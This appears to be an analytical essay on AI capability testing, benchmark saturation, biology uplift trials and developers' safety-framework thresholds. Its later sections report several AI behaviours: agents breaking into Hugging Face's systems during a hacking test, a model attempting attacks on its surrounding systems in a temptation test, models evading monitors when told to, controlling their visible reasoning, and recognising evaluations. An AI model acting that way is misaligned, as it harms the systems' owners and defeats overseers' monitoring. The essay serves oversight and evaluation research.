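- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
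- The network was small, with no real users or cloud services.
- A configuration error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.

The last of these matters most for interpreting the result, because the models solved an easier version of Zero Energy than AISI meant to build. It affects the comparison between models less, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every attempt. AISI also notes that the results could have been better with improved tools, a larger budget or a person directing the model, so a well-equipped attacker using these models may be able to do more than the test shows.

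The two models that solved every run still differ in cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Cost can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%, and it matters for security because attackers can run more attacks when each one is cheaper. But a model that is cheaper on this network is not necessarily better at getting into a more difficult one, so cost can replace only part of the information that the success rate no longer provides.

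### ExploitBench and the problem of seen answers

A score of 100% can also mean that the model had seen the answers. This is called contamination, and it happens when material from a test appears in a model's training data. Full marks on a contaminated test may not prove even the minimum ability that full marks on an easy test would, because the model could be recalling solutions that it couldn't have worked out.

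Public accounts of the flaws in ExploitBench can end up in training data, so Astra's perfect score there could reflect either its ability or prior exposure to the flaws. OpenAI's replacement consists of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI says it replaced the old test because of contamination, while noze says the reason was that the test failed to separate models.

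Memorisation could explain Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0%, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit than the old ones. To isolate the effect of memorisation, a tester would need to compare results on two groups of equally difficult flaws, one made public before the model's training and one after. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

Astra's perfect score probably reflected real skill, even if some of it came from recall. OpenAI reports that Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer flaws while writing far less text. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported, which it could not have memorised.

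METR faced a similar question about Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes when only METR's private tasks are counted. METR suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. Nearly all of it came from a handful of public tasks about optimising code, which Opus 4.6 also does unusually well elsewhere. Better results on public tasks can also be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers.

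OpenAI's replacement is also small, with only 20 flaws, so a score of 39% has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. But because Astra's score is near the middle of the scale, those 20 tasks provide about as much information about its ability as 100 tasks that it solved 95% of the time would.

### Whether test-makers can keep up

A test-maker with a limited budget has to choose between tasks that suit today's models and harder ones that only later models will solve. Suppose it can afford 100 tasks. It could set all of them at the current models' level or set half of them four units higher. With a = 1, the standard errors are:

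| Rise in model ability | All 100 tasks at today's level | 50 at today's level, 50 four units harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.43 |

Splitting the budget makes today's estimate a little worse and later ones much better. If a new test takes longer to build than models take to gain a few units of ability, the split is clearly the better choice. The harder tasks can also be useful immediately, because a model that fails all 50 of them very probably has a success rate below 6% on tasks of that kind. A developer needs this sort of evidence to rule out a severe capability, and success on the easier tasks can't provide it.

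The calculation assumes that the test-maker knows how hard each task is. Irregular's Medium and Hard labels suggest this is optimistic. A task that no model solves may also be faulty, and testers may not notice until a capable model attempts it. When METR enlarged its collection, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

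The time it takes to build a test makes the problem worse. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 2.6-fold in the five months that AISI needed for Zero Energy. A team that starts today, with the best models at a 40-hour horizon, would need tasks of about 105 hours for models to solve half of them on the day the test is ready. For models to still be at 50% a year after that, the tasks would need to take a person more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Measuring the length of such a task would mean paying several professionals to spend six months each on it, which is hardly practical.

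Very long tasks may not be harder for models than shorter ones. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that a project lasting months can usually be split into pieces that take a few weeks or less. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on a project of almost any size, provided other models can divide up the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding how their part fits into the whole. A colleague has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it, because the work that a team can't speed up by dividing it is closer to what makes a task hard.

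In March, Cotra thought METR might struggle to create new software tasks that could measure models through the end of 2026. A month later, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Both were at least partly too pessimistic, since METR extended the chart in its November update. Before that update, METR's method also required at least one to two weeks per evaluation, including time for people to check whether the model had cheated, and several prominent models had no published horizon.

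Models might eventually build the tests themselves, which would let test-making speed up as models improve, but they can't yet do it well. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The same models are improving quickly at tasks that a program can score, so their performance on the tests most in danger of saturation is rising faster than their ability to design replacements.

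Real software is an easier source of new tasks. Researchers constantly publish new flaws, so OpenAI could repeat its ExploitBench replacement every few months without inventing tasks, and FrontierCyber uses current products with no planted flaws. New flaws address contamination, but they aren't necessarily harder than old ones, so a model that improves enough will saturate each new set too. FrontierCyber's unsolved Elite challenges leave it more room to measure improvement, and its targets may become harder as their makers fix the flaws that models find.

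## What high biology scores say about real danger

A cyber range tests something fairly close to the real harm, because breaking into a well-defended simulated network takes much the same work as breaking into a real one. Biology tests are further from the real harm, because models take nearly all of them on a computer, while causing a biological disaster would require physical work in a laboratory.

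### From a score to an attack

An attacker would need to know the relevant biology, work out why experiments failed, carry out procedures by hand, obtain materials and a place to work, and use what they made. Failure at any step would stop the attack.

The most common tests cover only knowledge and troubleshooting. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biology evaluations for the research group Epoch AI and found three public tests in frequent use. One, WMDP, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge that often reminded them of a science quiz. Another, LAB-Bench, covers a broad range of research skills, including finding errors in protocols (written instructions for experiments). The test's makers inserted these errors, and Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

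They consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative. It poses practical laboratory problems that people can't easily solve by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

None of these tests measures manual skill. Developers test acquisition only in part, mostly by having people write plans that experts grade. Anthropic's (2026) system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5 also describes a test of whether models can get past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Mythos 5 did not reach the lower of the test's two levels of concern. Nobody can safely test the last step except on paper.

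### How the public tests filled up

Benchmarks made up about 40% of the biology evaluations that Anthropic reported for its latest model in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025, models clearly outscored the experts on most of these benchmarks and were approaching full marks. VCT was the exception, with a top score of 43.8%.

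Anthropic had called VCT saturated because its model had beaten the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, because even the top score was far from perfect. But a threshold at the expert average could no longer separate the best models. Anthropic still used that threshold in June 2026, when it listed scores of 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, 50% for Opus 4.7, 56% for Mythos 5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, all more than double the experts' 22.1%.

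The scores may also be levelling off, since Mythos 5 did no better than a model two months older. Ho and Berg note that VCT's questions are near the limit of what experts agree on, so the highest achievable score may be below 100%.

Small differences in score can also reflect how a model writes. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, although Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 and Opus 4.7 0.82. Anthropic says Mythos 5 gave shorter answers that left out small steps that earn marks, and does not believe the model is less capable.

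Developers' private evaluations are harder to interpret. In a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so Ho and Berg ask whether the AI group would have needed 125% to reach it. The system card did not give the maximum score. As far as the reviewers could tell, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they had run biology evaluations.

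Ho and Berg concluded that low scores are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous. They found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought nobody could rule it out, and that Anthropic was largely right to activate stricter safeguards for Opus 4.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone first took a four-hour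 course on using AI models.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless gene therapy virus. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI models and five people without them completed all three.

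| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, significantly more than the 62.5% of those without it. The whole AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, with an interval from one to 11 days. One positive result among so many comparisons could be luck, though success rate and completion time both favored AI.

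Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data suggest a modest benefit but are also compatible with no benefit.

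Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

### What the null result rules out

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. The observed difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9, so the trial is good evidence against the 15-point gain that the experts and forecasters predicted.

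The trial is much weaker evidence against the expected ratio. An increase from 12% to 27% is a factor of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. For rare disasters, the ratio matters more. If many people try something and few succeed, doubling the success rate doubles the number of successes, whether the rate was 6% or 0.06%.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

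The result also applies only to the models of the time. GPT-5 became available to participants in August 2025, late in the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only days before the end. This matters most for molecular cloning, where the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as people without it.

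Those were errors in analysis, a kind of work that computer-based tests measure and newer models tend to do better. Only 12 people with AI completed the cloning task, so at most 12 could have completed all three core tasks. A model that made fewer such errors might therefore raise the main result without teaching manual skills any better.

Success may have been easier in this set-up than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one process. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and become more skilled at using AI.

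### Other uplift trials

Most other uplift trials test what people can write or work out on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for problems from eight test sets. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is an exception. It compared the laboratory work of people using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with that of people using only the internet. Anthropic runs exercises on its own models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for the version released in November.

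| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| o1 pilot, laboratory | 10 novices | Internet only | Too small for a significant result |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer | 57 novices | Internet only | About 17% accuracy against 5% |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, written protocols | Biologists with PhDs | Internet only | Average score of 0.64 against 0.37 |
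| Anthropic, Mythos 5, written attack plans | 15 non-experts in five teams | None described | Every plan had critical gaps |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, crop protection | Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | None described | 16 hours for work that graders thought would take 72.5 working days |

The controlled trials found large gains in written and computer work, but small or uncertain gains in hands-on laboratory work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate as people without it. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores.

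AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem. Novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The researchers suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If they are right, some of the uplift in other trials comes from finding published information faster, and that part would be smaller for people who already know where to look. This result is less reliable than the others, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

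Novices using AI also often scored lower than the models did alone. On LAB-Bench, novices with AI scored 0.42, while the best model by itself scored 0.61. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with its help, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

Anthropic's crop exercise studied experts, whom the laboratory trials left out. Teams had to design a defence against a hypothetical plant disease, and two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no team worked without the model, so we can't tell whether the specialists would otherwise have won.

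The time savings are also only graders' estimates. For Mythos 5.2, they estimated that unaided teams would have needed 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The November tasks were different from the crop exercise, so the fall from 72.5 days to 15 does not mean the newer model helps less.

### Whether the untested steps are the hard ones

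This evidence may mean that saturated benchmarks overstate the danger, because nobody tests the hard steps. Ho and Berg describe two versions of this argument. In one, the obstacle is skill that people learn only by doing laboratory work, and in the other it is getting access to a suitable laboratory without attracting attention. They think both have some merit, but reply that many people already have laboratory access and that virologists do not single out manual skill as the main obstacle.

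The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the sceptics' conclusion better than their explanation. Access to models that beat experts on written tests did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks by many percentage points. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it. Far more people failed at cloning, which depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. The trial could not test the argument about access because everyone already had a laboratory.

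Even if the untested steps are hard, AI could multiply the number of people who succeed. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who get the science right from 5% to 17%, as in Zhang and colleagues' trial, and one novice in 50 can do the laboratory work. If the two abilities are unrelated, the share who can do both more than triples, from 0.1% to 0.34%. But if everyone who can do the laboratory work would have got the science right without AI, the share is 2% either way. Sceptics therefore need to show that the same people pass both steps, which no trial has measured.

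### Who has to prove what

On the other reading, once tests no longer show that a model is incapable, its developer should have to show that it is safe. Anthropic follows roughly this rule for its lower biological threshold, which concerns helping people with basic technical training to build known weapons. The company would place Mythos 5 above that threshold unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

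The laboratory trial does not provide such evidence. It could not exclude a doubling of success even for the models it tested, and Mythos 5 came out about ten months after the trial ended. But the trial shows how hard this burden is to meet. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Few developers could run a trial large enough to rule out a doubling before every release.

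A more workable rule would state in advance what result would change the decision. The METR essay suggests that a gain of 15 percentage points in a future trial would be easier to interpret now that researchers know how novices perform without AI. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but complained that the company had not explained what score would have put it above.

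The METR essay proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using benchmarks between trials. A developer could then release a model before the next trial and tighten its safeguards if the result was bad. This works only if the developer still controls access to the model, because it can't tighten safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded.

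## Safety frameworks when a danger threshold cannot be ruled out

The burden of proof matters because developers' duties under their own policies depend on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The Carnegie Endowment proposed if-then commitments, which require particular safeguards once tests show a particular ability. These commitments are clear about what to do when a model has crossed the threshold and when it hasn't, but offer little guidance when it may have. By 2026, several leading models were in that last category.

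### How a test result becomes a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It concerns only severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it, since it could do damage before release.

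OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that the company chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have the capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The committee weighs all the evidence and isn't bound by any single score. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

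If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the committee can end its assessment. A model that exceeds them may or may not have the dangerous capability. The developer can then treat the model as if it had crossed the danger threshold, look for other evidence, or rewrite the rule.

### Acting as if the model had crossed

Anthropic acted on this basis in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) with its own protections. ASL-3 applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In the planning trial that Ho and Berg questioned, people using Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only group's score and half of Anthropic's fivefold threshold. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model but decided that it could no longer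 do so. It activated ASL-3 without determining whether Opus 4 had crossed the danger threshold.

Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day as Claude Opus 4, raised scores by a factor of about 1.7 and stayed at ASL-2, so the two models were still assigned different levels. ASL-3 added tighter security against theft of the model and filters that check conversations for a narrow range of weapons-related content. Few customers ask about such content, so most would hardly notice if the precaution proved unnecessary. Anthropic could also relax the protections if later evidence showed that the model didn't need them.

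OpenAI followed similar reasoning in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model qualifies as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish and called its decision precautionary.

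Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family (Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the cheapest) as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so the grade no longer separated the flagship from the cheapest model. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, so a customer or tester could learn more about a model from its safeguards than from its grade.

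OpenAI has since retired the two tests it used to assess High cyber capability, CVE-Bench and an internal set of hacking challenges, because recent models had saturated them. That makes sense for a flagship model, but a small, cheap model might still fail those tests, and failure would be good evidence that it belongs below High. A developer that stops running easy tests on every model loses an inexpensive way to rule out High capability in the weaker ones.

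The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show that a precautionary grade can depend on how testers count refusals. Astra often refuses dangerous questions, so a low score could mean either that it can't answer them or that it won't. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as a success.

| Test of laboratory knowledge | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals as successes |
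|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds two of the four thresholds on its actual answers and three after the adjustment. On the tacit knowledge test, refusals alone account for the difference. The adjustment guards against underestimating a model, but training a model to refuse more can then push its score over a threshold without changing what it knows. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its adjusted scores mostly to such training. A version of the model without refusals would give a cleaner measurement, and OpenAI uses one for its Critical biology tests.

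OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and it accepts that further laboratory studies could change the classification. It is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because models may have saturated them. Retiring them would leave one test above its threshold and one below.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

The framework's rule for Critical capability was much stricter. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published the rule in April 2025, it had no model at that level and expected to revise the framework before it had one.

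A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks for them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's first pauses in the summer of 2026 followed an accident involving other models, in which AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by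 trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the accident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns. OpenAI also tightened security around Astra. It already required monitoring whenever its most capable models used tools in training or evaluations, and it extended this requirement to all tool use by Astra.

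A significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold on 18 August, along with OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. By then the company had a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the model seemed to have broken a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covered.

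OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The company had already imposed the new controls before the formal designation, so in practice it changed what it did when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

It is debatable how far OpenAI followed its own rule. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused only the work that failed its new requirements and continued some smaller-scale training. This is consistent with the rule if those requirements counted as a Critical standard, because the rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified one. But OpenAI itself decided whether they did, and on 18 August it still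 described revising its framework as future work.

It is also hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI later said it paused training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face accident. The wider monitoring of Astra is easier to credit to the threshold, because OpenAI added it because of the August finding. A company with no threshold might have done much of the rest after such an embarrassing break-in.

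The evidence for the designation was strong, though it did not match the definition exactly. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a target, its source code and common research tools, then supervised for safety without suggesting ideas, which matters because the definition excludes human help. In 29 hours, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

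One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The Safety Advisory Group could still reasonably judge that a model able to break into a browser and an operating system unaided had reached the Critical threshold. Waiting for Astra to break into many more systems would have made the finding more certain, but would also have meant developing a probably Critical model under weaker controls.

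For the release, OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It also ran a test based on the Hugging Face accident, giving models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

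OpenAI later added a warning that observing no failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

### What a shared top grade can still signal

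OpenAI's scale has no grade above Critical. Its 2025 revision also removed the Low and Medium grades because they had played no part in OpenAI's operations. That leaves three possible ratings in each category: below High, High, and Critical. Astra has the same cyber grade as three later models, but the grade still helps employees decide whether a model may run outside an isolated environment.

A tester deciding which of the four to examine first would learn more from the OpenAI report that Mowshowitz quotes. Both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. These findings bear on whether safeguards will hold, but could not change a capability grade that was already at its maximum.

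The other categories still separate some models. A model has High capability in AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. GPT-6 Astra did not reach that level, although it fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released at that level, while GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it.

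This distinction may not last, because OpenAI measures self-improvement against a 2024 baseline and help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. These fixed baselines prevent a series of small gains from going unnoticed. But once a model is far enough above a baseline, any more capable successor will be too, so the grade will eventually saturate if progress continues.

The highest risk rating in one category can also make another category seem less urgent. Mowshowitz thought the GPT-6.2 models were probably not Critical in biology, but would have worried more about that possibility if they had not already been Critical in cybersecurity. Strict isolation and monitoring reduce several dangers at once, but restricting help with hacking does not stop a customer from asking about biological viruses.

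The same grade can also cover both proven and suspected danger. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, but Fortune reported that the company had determined Astra presented a Critical risk. The distinction is easy to lose when both findings lead to the same safeguards. It still matters to outsiders because a suspected capability calls for more testing, while an established one calls for more protection.

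### Harder tests and staff opinion

A developer can look for better evidence instead of assuming the worst. To assess Critical biological capability, OpenAI retired two old tests and added three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored below all four current thresholds. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 at predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, and 0.45 against 0.75 at predicting which cells some bat coronaviruses could enter. The tests were hard enough for Astra to fail, so OpenAI could use the results to argue that Astra was below Critical.

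OpenAI still relied partly on human judgement, surveying 14 outside experts before it set thresholds for the new tests, and it calls those thresholds preliminary. The tasks are stand-ins for weapons work, and one concerns viruses that infect only bacteria, so a low score is reassuring only if a model that could design a dangerous new virus would do well on them.

Anthropic relied on judgement more directly in February 2026. Its threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this, and Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that the tests could no longer rule out the capability. The company instead based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that three months of work on tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in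 replacement for an entry-level researcher.

The staff used the model for real research, which is closer to the capability in question than a short coding test. They could notice failings that few benchmarks measure, such as losing track of priorities over a week. But they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they knew what their answers were for. Even if they had been a random sample, 16 negative answers would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of staff disagreed, and the whole group could still be wrong for the same reason.

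Their estimates of their own productivity gains, which ranged from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%, are a reason for caution. Some of this spread may reflect different kinds of work, but people also judge such gains badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools were much weaker then, so the trial provides little evidence about Opus 4.6, but it is good evidence against relying on self-reports.

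A better survey would include people with no stake in the release and ask them to name in advance a task that the model should fail if it is below the threshold. In addition to the survey, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, the kind of analysis its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Later that month, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained the change partly by what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models passed the quick biology tests but laboratory studies had not settled how high the risk was. According to Axios, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to manage them. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless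 of its competitors from what it believes the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, with outside review in some cases. For AI research, it replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a much higher one, an acceleration that would fit two years of past progress into one.

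One argument for the change is that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues conceded. The more expensive the required response, the more reason a company has not to declare a threshold crossed. A company that can admit to a danger without shutting down its main business may describe the danger more honestly.

OpenAI's experience both supports and weakens this argument. The company declared a model Critical even though doing so could trigger a halt under its policy, so a strict rule does not always lead a company to deny that a model has crossed the threshold. But OpenAI interpreted the halt narrowly, and Astra was on sale within four weeks. Its declaration is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if declaring a model Critical meant stopping for a year.

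Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Carnegie's if-then proposal and later joined Anthropic, defended the new version. He argued that one company's pause would achieve little while others continued, and that a policy does more good when it pushes staff towards demanding but achievable goals. This is a reasonable objection to promises that a company would break under pressure. But a company would also be expected to find this argument persuasive once its promise was about to become hard to keep, and committing in advance was mainly meant to prevent that kind of reasoning.

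Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and told *Time* magazine that abandoning yes-or-no thresholds could let danger build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Painter also took the change as a sign that Anthropic felt it had to triage because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. A Risk Report can describe a danger in far more detail than a grade can. But unless the policy states what the company will do at a given level of risk, readers can't check whether the company did it.

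About a week before activating ASL-3 in 2025, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered some employees with access to the systems that handle its models. There may have been good practical reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether a requirement narrowed just before it takes effect was changed for such reasons or because the change was convenient for the company.

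### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which correspond roughly to other companies' capability thresholds. The company also sets "alert thresholds" on its tests, below those levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies it more closely and can prepare safeguards before they become essential.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind tested it further and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro that November. In biology, the company took precautions when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold, although it had not established that the model had reached the critical level.

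This arrangement lets the developer report that a model is close to a danger threshold without calling it dangerous, which OpenAI's grades don't allow. It also gives the developer time to build safeguards, which can take months. But the alert must be easier to reach than the threshold, so a general rise in capabilities will saturate it sooner. After two successive flagship models have reached the same alert, a third reaching it adds hardly any information. The developer then has to rely on the follow-up study, where it is just as hard to prove that a capable model can't do something.

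### When precaution is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows why developers accept precaution at one threshold and resist it at another. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed, H the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Precaution is worthwhile when:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

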